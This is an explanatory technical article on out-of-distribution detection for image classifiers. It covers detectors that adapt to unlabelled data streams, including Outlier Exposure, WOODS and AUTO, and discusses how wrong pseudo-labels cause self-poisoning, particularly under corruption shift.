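# Test-time adaptation of out-of-distribution detectors on unlabelled data streams

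## What an out-of-distribution detector does and why it would learn from its own inputs

An image classifier gives every input a label from its training classes, including inputs that belong to none of them. A network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will label a photograph of a house number "truck" or "bird", sometimes with high confidence. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector picks out the inputs that the classifier should not label. Inputs from the training classes are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other class are OOD. The usual reason for wanting a detector, given in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), is that a system can send the flagged inputs to a person or fall back on a more cautious policy.

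Whether an input is in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution depends on its class. A blurred photograph of a truck is still ID for a classifier trained to recognize trucks. Researchers call the blur a covariate shift, a change in how known classes look.

Most detectors stay fixed after release, but some keep updating themselves on the unlabelled inputs that arrive during deployment (the stream), which is called test-time adaptation. The appeal of this practice and its main danger both come from the lack of labels.

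### Scores and thresholds

A detector computes a numerical score for each input and flags the input if the score falls below a threshold. A higher score means the input looks more like ID data, though some authors use the opposite sign.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which needs only the classifier's own output. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its raw outputs into one probability per class, with the probabilities summing to one, and the MSP is the largest of them. An input with class probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 scores 0.90, and one with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 scores 0.40. The score works to the extent that classifiers are less confident on unfamiliar inputs, which is true on average but far from always.

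Another family of scores measures distance. The network turns each input into a vector of features, and OOD inputs tend to land further from the training data than ID inputs do. *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds on a version that scales each feature vector to length one and returns minus the distance from the input's vector to its *k*-th nearest training vector. The designer sets the threshold so that 95% of held-out ID inputs pass.

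Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared both scores on the same networks in *AUTO*. With a classifier for CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, and a threshold that accepted 95% of ID inputs, MSP accepted an average of 83.5% of OOD inputs across six datasets, and the nearest-neighbour score accepted 71.3%. With the ten-class CIFAR-10, the figures were 46.5% and 36.7%. Fixed detectors of this kind leave a lot of room for improvement.

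### Three measurements, and two meanings of "FPR"

Suppose a detector gives these scores to twenty ID inputs and five OOD inputs (the numbers are invented):

| Kind | Scores |
| --- | --- |
| ID | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.40 |
| OOD | 0.89, 0.62, 0.55, 0.45, 0.30 |

At a threshold of 0.60, the detector accepts nineteen of the twenty ID inputs (95%) and two of the five OOD inputs, the ones at 0.89 and 0.62. **FPR95** is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs, so here it is 40%. Lower is better. The **false-alarm rate** is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags, which here is one in twenty, or 5%.

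**AUROC** needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. In the table, the ID input has the higher score in 86 of the 100 possible ID–OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 0.86. A detector that scored inputs at random would get 0.5 on average.

False positive rate (FPR) has more than one meaning because authors disagree about which kind of input counts as positive. Yang and colleagues use it, as above, for the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts. Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the table, this requires catching all five OOD inputs, which takes a threshold of 0.90 and flags ten of the twenty ID inputs, so the same scores have an FPR95 of 50%. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution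 Detection*, also uses FPR for the share of ID inputs flagged (the false-alarm rate), but at a threshold meant to flag a chosen share of them, usually 10%. AUROC is the same under either definition of the positive class, provided the score's sign is flipped when the definition changes.

### Why ID data is not enough

A designer who has only in-distribution (ID) data can locate the known classes but can't tell where unknown ones will appear. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this problem in a theorem.

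In their setting, the training data are all ID, and the test inputs include an unknown share of OOD inputs. A classifier's risk is its error on ID inputs, weighted by the ID share, plus its error on OOD inputs, weighted by the OOD share. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm, given enough ID data, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest risk available to its family of classifiers. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration and at every OOD share.

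A classifier's risk is a weighted average of its fixed errors on ID and OOD data, so plotting it against the OOD share gives a straight line. The best achievable risk at each share is the lower edge of all such lines. An algorithm that receives only ID data has no information about the OOD share, so it has to return one classifier for all shares. That classifier can achieve the best risk at every share only if the lower edge is itself straight. Fang and colleagues call this the linear condition and prove that learning is impossible without it.

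The condition fails when ID and OOD overlap, meaning that some inputs could have come from either source. The best policy is then to accept those inputs when outliers are rare and reject them when outliers are common, so the edge bends. Therefore, no algorithm can learn OOD detection across all possible distributions for any family of classifiers that does more than give every input the same verdict.

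Even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap, out-of-distribution detection is not learnable in general. Fang and colleagues prove this for detector families of limited complexity that can flag any given point and have no limit on how many points they accept. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) extends the work and shows that the impossibility also holds when performance is measured by AUROC.

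The same 2022 paper also gives conditions under which OOD detection can be learned, and it predicts success where OOD images differ clearly from ID images in both content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, which does not require a single guarantee covering every case. The advice not to expect one algorithm to work everywhere still holds. A detector needs either an assumption about the outliers or some information about them.

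Zhang and colleagues show with a toy example how much that information helps. Each input is a single number. ID inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs follow a narrower one centred on 2. A designer who knows only the ID curve might flag everything above 1.96, the usual 95% cut-off, and would miss nearly half of the OOD inputs. A designer who also knew roughly where the OOD inputs lie would lower the cut-off to 1.35, which classifies 91% of ID inputs and 90% of OOD inputs correctly.

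### Collecting outliers before release

Outlier Exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, gets its information from a stand-in. The designer collects a large set of images that do not belong to the known classes and trains the classifier to be unsure about them. The loss is

> average over ID images of [−log *p*(*y* | *x*)] + λ × average over outliers of [−(1/*K*) Σ log *p*(*c* | *x*)]

where *p*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that the classifier gives to class *c* for image *x*, *y* is the correct class, *K* is the number of classes and the sum runs over all of them. The first term is ordinary classification training. The second is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly, at 1/*K* per class, so training on it pushes the MSP score of outliers down. The weight λ was 0.5 in the image experiments.

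Training on stand-in outliers improves detection of outliers from other sources. With a large scrape of web images as the stand-ins, average AUROC on these other outliers rose from 0.731 to 0.879 for a CIFAR-100 classifier and from 0.649 to 0.922 for one trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A house-number classifier exposed to natural photographs also learned to detect emojis. The choice of stand-in matters, though. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noise-distorted images, the network memorised the noise and detected new kinds of outlier no better than before.

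WOODS, introduced by Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, replaces the stand-in data with inputs that the classifier receives in use. The designer saves this mixture of ID and OOD inputs without labelling it, and later fine-tunes the classifier offline to detect outliers as well. Training makes the detector accept as few of the saved inputs as possible while flagging at most 5% of a separate set of known ID inputs and keeping its classification loss on known examples below a limit.

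The constraint on ID inputs makes the unlabelled mixture usable. Suppose 10% of the saved inputs are OOD. A detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs will accept at least 85.5% of the mixture, since 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and any inputs it accepts beyond that are outliers. Lowering the total while meeting the constraint therefore means rejecting outliers, and the method never has to decide whether a particular saved input is ID or OOD. It needs more saved inputs when outliers are rare, because the error term in the accompanying guarantee is inversely proportional to the OOD share.

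WOODS had an average FPR95 of 11.5% with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and a mixture that was 10% OOD. Outlier Exposure trained on the same mixture had 18.9%, and the best of six detectors without access to the mixture had 59.6%. In these tests, the test outliers came from the same dataset as the outliers in the mixture. When the test outliers were house numbers, WOODS had an FPR95 of 0.5% if the mixture also contained house numbers and 71.7% if the mixture's outliers were random web images. Katz-Samuels and colleagues also used known outliers for validation, and these may not be available in a real deployment.

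Researchers still use the method. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant-disease images, includes WOODS and describes its assumption about data as the most realistic of any method in the study. But the gap between 0.5% and 71.7% suggests that a saved sample helps only as far as it resembles the data that comes next. Yang and colleagues tested this directly by changing the outliers. A WOODS detector had an FPR95 of 24.3% on the outliers it was prepared for. On the different set that followed, it lost most of that benefit, with an FPR95 of 75.9% against 80.8% for plain MSP.

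### Three things a deployed detector can change

The obvious next step is for the detector to keep learning as inputs arrive. Balachandran groups existing methods by what they update, and that choice determines what an update can damage.

A method can update the **network's weights**, as Yang and colleagues' AUTO does. This changes the features, scores and class predictions at once, which makes it the most powerful option but also means it can damage all three.

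A method can instead leave the network unchanged and update a **bank**, a store of examples or features that the detector uses to compute a score. The nearest-neighbour score already uses a bank of training features, and AdaODD, by Zhang and colleagues, adds test features to it. Updating the bank can change the scores but not the class predictions. The scores get worse if the bank fills with entries of the wrong kind. The fraction of wrong entries is the bank's impurity.

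A method can instead update only the **threshold**. This changes the trade-off between missed outliers and false alarms but not the AUROC, because every input keeps its score.

All three need some substitute for labels. Most methods that change weights or banks use pseudo-labels, which are labels that the system assigns to inputs itself and then learns from. For example, a detector might treat every input that scores below some margin as OOD and train on it as such. This is circular, but it can still help. A pseudo-labelling baseline in *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) kept only the predictions above a confidence threshold and trained the classifier on them as if they were correct. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the unadapted classifier had an error of 67.2%. Re-estimating the means and variances that the network uses to normalise its features reduced the error to 42.6%.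 The pseudo-labelling baseline reached 41.2%, so the pseudo-labels themselves contributed only a small improvement.

Training on pseudo-labels of only one kind can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through later updates, even if the labels are correct. When Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 network during testing on suspected outliers alone, its accuracy on the known classes fell from 77.5% to 65.9%.

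### Why more confidence is the wrong goal

Test-time adaptation was already an active field before anyone applied it to OOD detection. Its best-known method, Tent, by Wang and colleagues, adapts a classifier to covariate shift by making its predictions more confident. Tent measures confidence by entropy, −Σ *p* log *p* over the classes, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread out. The two predictions from earlier, with top probabilities of 0.90 and 0.40, have entropies of 0.39 and 1.08.

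For each batch of inputs, Tent re-estimates the mean and variance that the network's normalisation layers use. It then adjusts the scale and shift parameters in those layers, which make up less than 1% of the network, to lower the average entropy of the network's predictions. On ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs, this reduced the error to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for re-estimating the means and variances alone. Confident predictions are more often correct, so making predictions more confident should, on balance, move them towards the right class.

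An OOD input has no correct class. Lowering the entropy of the classifier's prediction on it raises the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which an MSP detector needs to be low to flag the input as OOD. Outlier Exposure instead trains the classifier to give high-entropy predictions on outliers.

In *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024) measured the effect on streams of corrupted images, half ID and half OOD. Tent lowered AUROC from 0.78 to 0.65 on CIFAR-10 and raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 on CIFAR-100. Tent's normalisation step alone, which re-estimates the means and variances, gave 0.80 on CIFAR-10 and 0.72 on CIFAR-100. Tent's gain on CIFAR-100 therefore came from normalisation, and adding the entropy step made detection worse on both datasets.

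The damage seems to come from sharpening every prediction. EATA, a relative of Tent that skips high-entropy inputs and includes a penalty against forgetting, reached 0.84 and 0.89 in the same comparison. *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization* (2025) argues that such selective methods still do little to widen the entropy gap between known and unknown inputs. Its method, like that of Gao and colleagues, lowers entropy on inputs that look ID and raises it on inputs that look OOD. This requires a filter to tell the two apart, and the model then trains on the filter's mistakes.

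### How many suspected outliers are real

How many mistakes a filter makes depends heavily on how common outliers are. Take a filter that flags 5% of ID inputs and 80% of OOD inputs. Its FPR95 is 20%, which is far better than any detector trained on ID data alone in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 comparison, where the best managed 54.9%. In a stream of 10,000 inputs, it flags the following:

| OOD share | ID inputs flagged | OOD inputs flagged | Flagged inputs that are really OOD |
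| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 495 | 80 | 14% |
| 5% | 475 | 400 | 46% |
| 10% | 450 | 800 | 64% |
| 50% | 250 | 4,000 | 94% |

The pseudo-label "OOD" is nearly always correct when half the inputs are OOD, but with the same filter, it is wrong six times out of seven when only 1% are. FPR95 and AUROC don't reflect this difference because neither depends on the OOD share. If a bank of suspected outliers took in everything flagged at a 1% share, 86% of its initial contents would be in-distribution inputs.

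A stricter filter helps somewhat. But if 1% of inputs were OOD and the filter flagged 40% of those and 0.5% of ID inputs, more than half of the inputs it flagged would still be ID.

Pseudo-labels for the known classes have the reverse problem, becoming less reliable as the OOD share rises. Among the inputs that the original filter accepts, 0.2% are OOD when the OOD share is 1%, and 17% are OOD when it is 50%. Learning from accepted inputs is therefore safest when OOD inputs are rare, unlike learning from flagged inputs, which is safest when they are common.

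Published benchmarks tend to contain a high share of OOD inputs. Yang and colleagues set the share to 50% in their main CIFAR experiments, and Gao and colleagues made half of every batch OOD. Balachandran says low OOD shares are normal in production monitoring. If that is right, the main reported gains for methods that learn from suspected outliers come from the conditions that suit them best.

If the detector is fixed, the 495 false alarms in the table's first row take reviewers some time but don't change how it treats the next batch. A detector that learns from what it flags would treat those 495 inputs as examples of unknown classes, although they belong to known ones, and may flag more ID inputs in the next batch as a result. Balachandran proves that a harmless drift in the known classes and an influx of outliers can produce exactly the same unlabelled stream, so the detector cannot always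 determine which row of the table applies.

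## AUTO: retraining a classifier on inputs it suspects are outliers

AUTO, short for adaptive outlier optimization, retrains the classifier whenever an input looks like an outlier. Yang and colleagues designed it as a version of Outlier Exposure that runs after release. It still trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on outliers, but a filter now selects those outliers from the stream, one image at a time and without labels. When the filter selects an ID image by mistake, training lowers the network's confidence on a class it should recognize. Most of AUTO's parts are meant to limit this damage.

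### How the filter picks inputs

AUTO compares each input's maximum softmax probability (MSP) with two margins. The designer sets both before deployment, using the network's confidence on its own training images. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those training scores, the margins are

> ID margin: *m*_in = μ + *k*₁σ
>
> outlier margin: *m*_out = μ − *k*₂σ

AUTO treats an input that scores above the ID margin as an example of the class the network predicts for it, and one that scores below the outlier margin as a suspected outlier. It doesn't learn from inputs that score between the two margins.

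For most networks, Yang and colleagues used *k*₁ = 0 and *k*₂ = 3. Their main test network, a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, had a mean training confidence of 0.9977 and a standard deviation of 0.0111. The ID margin is therefore 0.9977. The outlier margin is 0.9977 − 3 × 0.0111 = 0.9644, so an image that the network classifies with 95% confidence counts as a suspected outlier.

The margin is this high because the network classifies its training images with near-total confidence. It classifies only 77.5% of new CIFAR-100 images correctly, so a fair number of ordinary test images probably fall below 0.9644. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the initial margin misidentifies some ID inputs, but they don't report how many.

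The exact position of the margin hardly matters on this network. Estimating μ and σ from 100 training images puts the margin at 0.991, and using 1,000 images puts it at 0.954. FPR95 on Places365, a set of scene photographs, stayed between 45.9% and 47.0% across all the sample sizes tested. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet was far more sensitive to the margin's position. Its FPR95 on texture images was 27.7% with *k*₂ = 0 and 53.1% with *k*₂ = 3. Yang and colleagues chose these constants using known outliers, which a real deployment may not have.

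### A margin that can only fall

Training on outliers lowers the network's confidence on every kind of input, so a fixed outlier margin would catch more and more ID images as the stream went on. AUTO responds by lowering the margin each time it finds a suspected outlier. If the input's score is *S* and AUTO has already recorded *M* suspected outliers, the rule is

> if *S* < *m*_out: new *m*_out = (*M* × *m*_out + *S*) / (*M* + 1)
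>
> otherwise: *m*_out stays the same

The paper does not give the starting value of *M*. If it is zero, the first suspected outlier's score replaces the initial margin, and from then on the margin equals the average score of all suspected outliers so far. Here is how that works on six inputs with invented scores:

| Input | Score | Margin before | Suspected outlier? | Margin after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
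| 1 | 0.95 | 0.964 | yes | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.950 | no | 0.950 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.950 | yes | 0.775 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.775 | no | 0.775 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.775 | yes | 0.650 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.650 | no | 0.650 |

Inputs 4 and 6 would both have counted as outliers at the start of the stream. The margin can only fall, because AUTO changes it only by averaging in a lower score.

This makes the filter stricter over time, which should reduce false alarms. However, AUTO then learns from a new outlier only if it scores below the average of the earlier ones. Outliers of a familiar kind can keep qualifying because training keeps pushing their scores down. A new kind that the network misclassifies more confidently may never qualify, since AUTO has no rule for raising the margin again.

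### What one suspected outlier changes

Each suspected outlier triggers a small amount of training, which minimises a sum of three losses:

> *L* = *L*_id + λ₁ *L*_ood + λ₂ *L*_sc, with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1

**The outlier loss** is the one from Outlier Exposure, applied to a single image *x*:

> *L*_ood = −(1/*K*) Σ log *p*(*c* | *x*)

where the sum runs over the *K* classes. The gradient of this loss with respect to the raw output for class *c* is *p*(*c* | *x*) − 1/*K*. For a CIFAR-100 image classified with 95% confidence, that comes to 0.94 for the predicted class and about −0.01 for each of the other 99. The training step therefore acts almost entirely against the predicted class. If the image really shows an apple and the network recognized it, the network becomes less sure about apples.

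**The memory loss** pulls the other way. AUTO keeps a small ID bank with one example per class, which it fills at the start with random training images. Whenever an input scores above the ID margin, it replaces the stored example of its predicted class. The loss is ordinary classification loss on the bank:

> *L*_id = average over (*x*, *y*) in the bank of [−log *p*(*y* | *x*)]

AUTO computes this loss only when it has a suspected outlier, so an input that the network classifies confidently changes the bank but not the network. The bank's labels are all correct at first, and pseudo-labels gradually replace them. If the network misclassifies an outlier with more than 99.77% confidence, that outlier enters the bank as an example of a known class. Every later update then reinforces the mistake until another confidently classified input replaces the outlier in the bank.

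**The consistency loss** penalises disagreement with a frozen copy of the original network. Suppose the original network assigns the suspected outlier to class *a* and the updated network assigns it to class *b*. Then

> *L*_sc = 0 if *a* = *b*
>
> *L*_sc = *p*(*b* | *x*) − *p*(*a* | *x*) + φ otherwise

where both probabilities come from the updated network and φ is 0.2. If the original network's answer was "apple", and the updated one gives "pear" a probability of 0.50 and "apple" 0.30, the loss is 0.40. Reducing it moves probability from pear back to apple. An ID image that the filter has misjudged may then lose confidence but keep its correct class.

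The constant φ in the printed loss has no effect on training, because it is added to one of the two cases and so disappears from the gradient. Yang and colleagues nevertheless warn against setting φ too high, so their code may use a different form of the loss.

AUTO takes two training steps on each suspected outlier and changes only the last of the network's four blocks of layers. Processing an input takes about 3.4 times as long as with a frozen network, which needs roughly 5 milliseconds.

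Anyone reproducing the method should be careful with the pseudo-code in the paper's appendix. It has no step that lowers the outlier margin, and it sums the losses over the bank where the formula averages them. With 100 classes, summing gives the known examples 100 times as much weight.

### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

In the main CIFAR-100 test, half of the stream was OOD, and all the outliers in a given run came from one dataset. These are the FPR95 values for ResNet-34:

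| Outliers | Plain MSP | AUTO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSUN-Resize (scenes) | 84.87% | 0.74% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 84.77% | 0.96% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 84.58% | 1.52% |
| LSUN-Crop (scenes) | 86.00% | 3.54% |
| Textures | 80.15% | 18.07% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 80.81% | 46.27% |
| Average | 83.53% | 11.85% |

The two averages use different scores, MSP for the unadapted network and energy for AUTO. Energy is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the network's raw outputs, and it tends to be higher for ID inputs. The unadapted network had an FPR95 of 82.65% with energy, and AUTO had 13.29% with MSP. AUTO lowers FPR95 by about 70 points with either score.

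WOODS, which trains on a saved sample of the same kind of outliers before release, averaged 34.90% in this comparison, and Outlier Exposure averaged 58.52%. On CIFAR-10, where ordinary detectors do better, AUTO was no longer the best method. It reduced FPR95 from 46.49% to 6.47%, but Outlier Exposure had 6.02%, and a version of Outlier Exposure that trains on energy had 2.93%.

Even after adaptation, the network accepted nearly half of the Places365 images. CIFAR-100 has classes such as forest, mountain and sea, so these photographs may be closer to the network's training images. The average of 11.85% is low largely because four of the datasets are very easy for AUTO to separate.

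On ImageNet, AUTO reduced the average FPR95 of a ResNet-50 from 64.74% to 13.47%, compared with 28.57% for the best fixed detector tested. But the ResNet-50's accuracy on the known classes fell from 76.12% to 73.38%. A wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 lost 2.13 points of accuracy, although the paper's text gives the loss as 1.13. The vision transformer's accuracy rose from 78.01% to 79.45%.

Yang and colleagues call the losses acceptable and say that they will not affect safe deployment, but that depends on how common outliers are. If 10 of 1,000 inputs were OOD and the ImageNet results carried over unchanged, the ResNet-50 would miss about 5 fewer outliers but misclassify about 27 more of the known images, which would be worse overall for many uses.

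### Which parts prevent forgetting

Yang and colleagues switched the three losses on and off with ResNet-34 and CIFAR-100:

| Losses used | FPR95 | ID accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain MSP) | 83.53% | 77.51% |
| Memory only | 79.89% | 77.50% |
| Outliers only | 60.26% | 65.92% |
| Outliers and memory | 12.54% | 77.55% |
| All three | 11.85% | 77.90% |

The memory fully reverses the catastrophic forgetting caused by training on suspected outliers alone. It also accounts for most of the improvement in detection, since training on outliers alone only lowers FPR95 to 60.26%. This is probably because a network trained only on outliers becomes less confident on all inputs. Detection needs a gap in confidence between ID and OOD inputs, and the stored examples keep confidence high on the ID ones.

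The consistency loss improved FPR95 by only 0.7 points and accuracy by only 0.35. Gradually reducing its weight during the stream lowered FPR95 slightly further, to 10.92%, and left accuracy at 77.83%.

The choice of which weights to update matters about as much as the memory:

| Part of the network updated | FPR95 | ID accuracy | Processing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First block | 77.72% | 78.27% | 1.8× |
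| Third block | 35.18% | 75.38% | 2.9× |
| Last block | 11.85% | 77.90% | 3.4× |
| Normalisation layers | 20.21% | 77.32% | 3.1× |
| Final classification layer | 80.01% | 78.02% | 1.5× |
| All weights | 35.46% | 64.57% | 11.2× |

Updating the whole network reduced accuracy to 64.57%, even with the memory and the consistency loss in use. This was slightly lower than the accuracy after training the last block on outliers alone. Updating only the final classification layer barely improved detection, which suggests that AUTO works by changing the features.

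Yang and colleagues also tested whether the memory needs to collect examples from the stream, by replacing it with a fixed bank of class prototypes built from known ID data. With the MSP score and a stream that was half OOD, FPR95 was almost the same with the fixed bank (13.21%) as with the updated one (13.29%), and accuracy was about one percentage point higher with the fixed bank (78.27% compared with 77.16%).

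Yang and colleagues kept the updated bank anyway, because it is more convenient and a deployment may lack the ID data to build prototypes. A team that still has its training data can set aside a reserve of known ID examples before deployment and never update it, so that no wrong pseudo-label can get in.

### New outliers and mixtures of outliers

Yang and colleagues tested whether continued learning helps AUTO cope when the outliers change. They gave a CIFAR-100 network a stream with LSUN-Resize outliers, followed by one with Places365 outliers. AUTO had an FPR95 of 0.74% on the first and 51.75% on the second. WOODS did little better than plain MSP on Places365, so continuing to learn helped. Accuracy on the known classes also held up, and was 77.42% at the end.

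The paper also claims that the earlier outliers helped AUTO on Places365. It compares the 51.75% with 52.35% for a network run directly on Places365. But the 52.35% comes from AUTO with the MSP score, and the sequential run seems to have used energy, since its 0.74% on LSUN-Resize matches the energy result exactly (MSP gave 0.70%). With energy, the direct run had 46.27%. If the sequential run also used energy, the earlier outliers made detection of the later ones about 5 points worse.

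Mixing different kinds of outliers in one stream causes a similar problem. A fixed detector's result on a mixture is the average of its results on the parts, because no input affects the score of another. MSP had 82.69% on a mixture of Places365 and house numbers, close to the 82.79% average of its two separate results. AUTO's separate results average 23.6%, but it had 42.16% on the mixture. Mixing therefore removes much of AUTO's benefit, though its result is still far better than MSP's and better than the 73.32% of WOODS.

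The falling margin could explain both results. House numbers and LSUN-Resize images are easy to learn, so their scores drop quickly and lower the margin. The scene photographs in Places365 keep higher scores. Once the margin is below those scores, AUTO stops training on the scenes, even though it would have picked many of them at the start. This is a guess, because Yang and colleagues don't report how the margin changed during these runs. Logging the margin would be an easy way to check.

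### How many outliers AUTO needs

Detection also depends on how much of the stream is OOD. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, FPR95 was as follows:

| OOD share | Textures | Places365 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No updating (frozen baseline) | 78.55% | 81.50% |
| 10% | 44.86% | 77.80% |
| 30% | 23.05% | 52.87% |
| 50% | 19.11% | 47.54% |
| 70% | 16.49% | 46.34% |
| 90% | 23.50% | 42.12% |

The frozen baseline is the same network with all updating switched off. On Places365, AUTO improves on it by 34 points when half of the stream is OOD, but by less than 4 points when a tenth is OOD. Yang and colleagues did not test streams with a smaller share of OOD inputs.

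Their explanation is that more outliers mean more training steps. Another possible cause is that when the OOD share is low, a larger fraction of the suspected outliers are really ID images. The experiment can't separate the two. A longer stream would solve the problem if AUTO is merely slow at low OOD shares, but would add to the damage if it is learning from wrong labels.

The Textures result worsens from 16.49% to 23.50% as the OOD share rises from 70% to 90%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the memory, which outliers can contaminate when they make up most of the stream.

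These figures conflict with the paper's test of the fixed bank, where AUTO's average FPR95 over all six outlier datasets is 13.14% at κ = 0.9 (κ is the share of inputs that are ID). If κ = 0.9 means a 10% OOD share, as it does in the table above, the results for Textures and Places365 would put the average at 20.4% or more, even if AUTO caught every outlier from the other four datasets. The fixed-bank test used the MSP score, but that is unlikely to explain the difference, because the choice of score changed the average by only 1.4 points in the main experiment.

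The simplest explanation is that κ stands for the OOD share in the fixed-bank test, which would make the results consistent. At κ = 0.9, the fixed bank had an FPR95 of 11.84%, 1.3 points lower than the updated one. If 90% of that stream was OOD, the fixed bank helped most where contamination should be worst, but if only 10% was, the advantage needs another explanation.

### Tent on a stream with outliers

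Yang and colleagues also compared AUTO with Tent, which adapts a classifier by making its predictions more confident. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images mixed with outliers, Tent had an FPR95 of 86.32% and an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 83.53% and 0.743 for plain MSP. Tent's accuracy on the known classes was 67.01%, more than ten percentage points below the unadapted network's.

According to the paper, the outliers in this test were Places365 images. But its figures for MSP and AUTO, 83.53% and 13.29%, are the same as their averages over all six datasets. On Places365 alone, they were 80.81% and 52.35%. It is therefore unclear which outliers Tent was tested on. Tent did worse than plain MSP in either case, but AUTO's apparent 73-point lead over Tent could be much too large.

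*On the Robustness of Open World Test Time Training* (2023) supports the general finding about Tent. It mixed house-number images into a stream of corrupted CIFAR-10 images and found that Tent and several related methods performed substantially worse.

### Why the labels invert under corruption

AUTO's worst result came from changing the known classes. Yang and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-100 test images with CIFAR-100-C, which contains the same kinds of objects under blur, noise and other corruptions, and used Places365 as the outliers:

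| Method | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain MSP | 92.75% | 0.543 | 20.49% |
| Tent | 90.05% | 0.612 | 59.45% |
| AUTO | 100.00% | 0.032 | 19.91% |

An AUROC of 0.032 (3.20 on the paper's percentage scale) is far worse than guessing. If we pair a random outlier with a random known object, the outlier scores higher about 97 times in 100, so AUTO had learned to separate the two groups almost perfectly but ranked them in the wrong order.

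The filter, which relies on the MSP score, starts this process. Corruption makes the network much less confident about known objects, so many of them fall below the outlier margin. With an AUROC of 0.543, MSP barely distinguishes corrupted known objects from real outliers. AUTO therefore trains the network to be unsure about corrupted apples and trucks, while the bank, which starts with clean training images, keeps it confident about clean ones.

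The network can most easily satisfy both demands by separating corrupted images from clean ones. The description of the test suggests that the Places365 images were not corrupted. If so, they look more like the images in the bank than the corrupted apples do, and they keep their high scores. The scores of the known objects fall, which makes those objects more likely to count as outliers next time, and the margin falls with the scores. This is self-poisoning, in which a detector's wrong pseudo-labels make further wrong pseudo-labels more likely.

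Another test supports this account. When Yang and colleagues mixed clean CIFAR-100 images with corrupted ones and treated the corrupted ones as outliers, AUTO separated them with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.740 for MSP. AUTO evidently learns to tell clean images from corrupted ones very easily. The consistency loss can't help much either, because it ties AUTO to the predictions of the frozen network, which is wrong about roughly 80% of the corrupted images.

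Yang and colleagues reply that this is a different task. They consider it unreasonable to expect OOD detectors to handle covariate shift in the known classes, or Tent to handle outliers, and say that handling both together needs new methods.

AUTO may not have been meant for streams in which the known classes change, but someone who has deployed it can't always tell when this happens. A camera lens can fog up without warning, and the unlabelled stream won't show whether the known classes or the outliers have changed. Plain MSP becomes nearly useless on such a stream, and AUTO becomes worse than useless because it accepts the outliers and flags the known objects.

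### Catching a reversal

The same reversal can happen without any change to the network's weights. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes DART, a detector that leaves the network frozen and tracks two averages of its features, one for suspected ID inputs and one for suspected outliers. DART scores each input by how close its features are to each average. If early pseudo-labels are bad enough, the average for suspected ID inputs can end up nearer the outliers and the other nearer the ID inputs, and later updates then keep them there.

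DART checks for this at regular intervals. It computes a separate ID average from the inputs that MSP considers ID, and swaps its two tracked averages if both of these conditions hold:

- The tracked ID average is more than twice as far from the MSP-based average as the tracked outlier average is.
- The tracked ID average also points in a less similar direction, as measured by cosine similarity.

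A similar check on AUTO could use the frozen copy of the network that AUTO already keeps. But the check would be weak in the case where AUTO failed, because the frozen network's MSP had an AUROC of only 0.543 there, and a swap based on so little information could easily be wrong.

Lee and colleagues also work with a milder kind of stream. They assume that ID and OOD inputs undergo the same covariate shift, as when fog covers the whole road, and they corrupt both in their experiments. A detector therefore can't use corruption to tell which inputs are OOD.

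### Known classes with few examples

Clean images of known classes can also look like outliers if the training data contained few examples of those classes. Networks tend to be less confident on rare classes, so a filter that selects low-confidence inputs will include these images. AUTO would then train the network to be even less confident on those classes.

Miao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation*, say that AUTO does not work well in this setting. Their own method, AdaptOD, has a very similar filter, which flags an input if its energy is more than three standard deviations below the training mean. Unlike AUTO, it keeps this threshold fixed and never retrains the network during deployment. It only updates a running average of the network's outputs on suspected outliers:

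> new *P* = (*M* × *P* + exp *f*(*x*)) / (*M* + 1)

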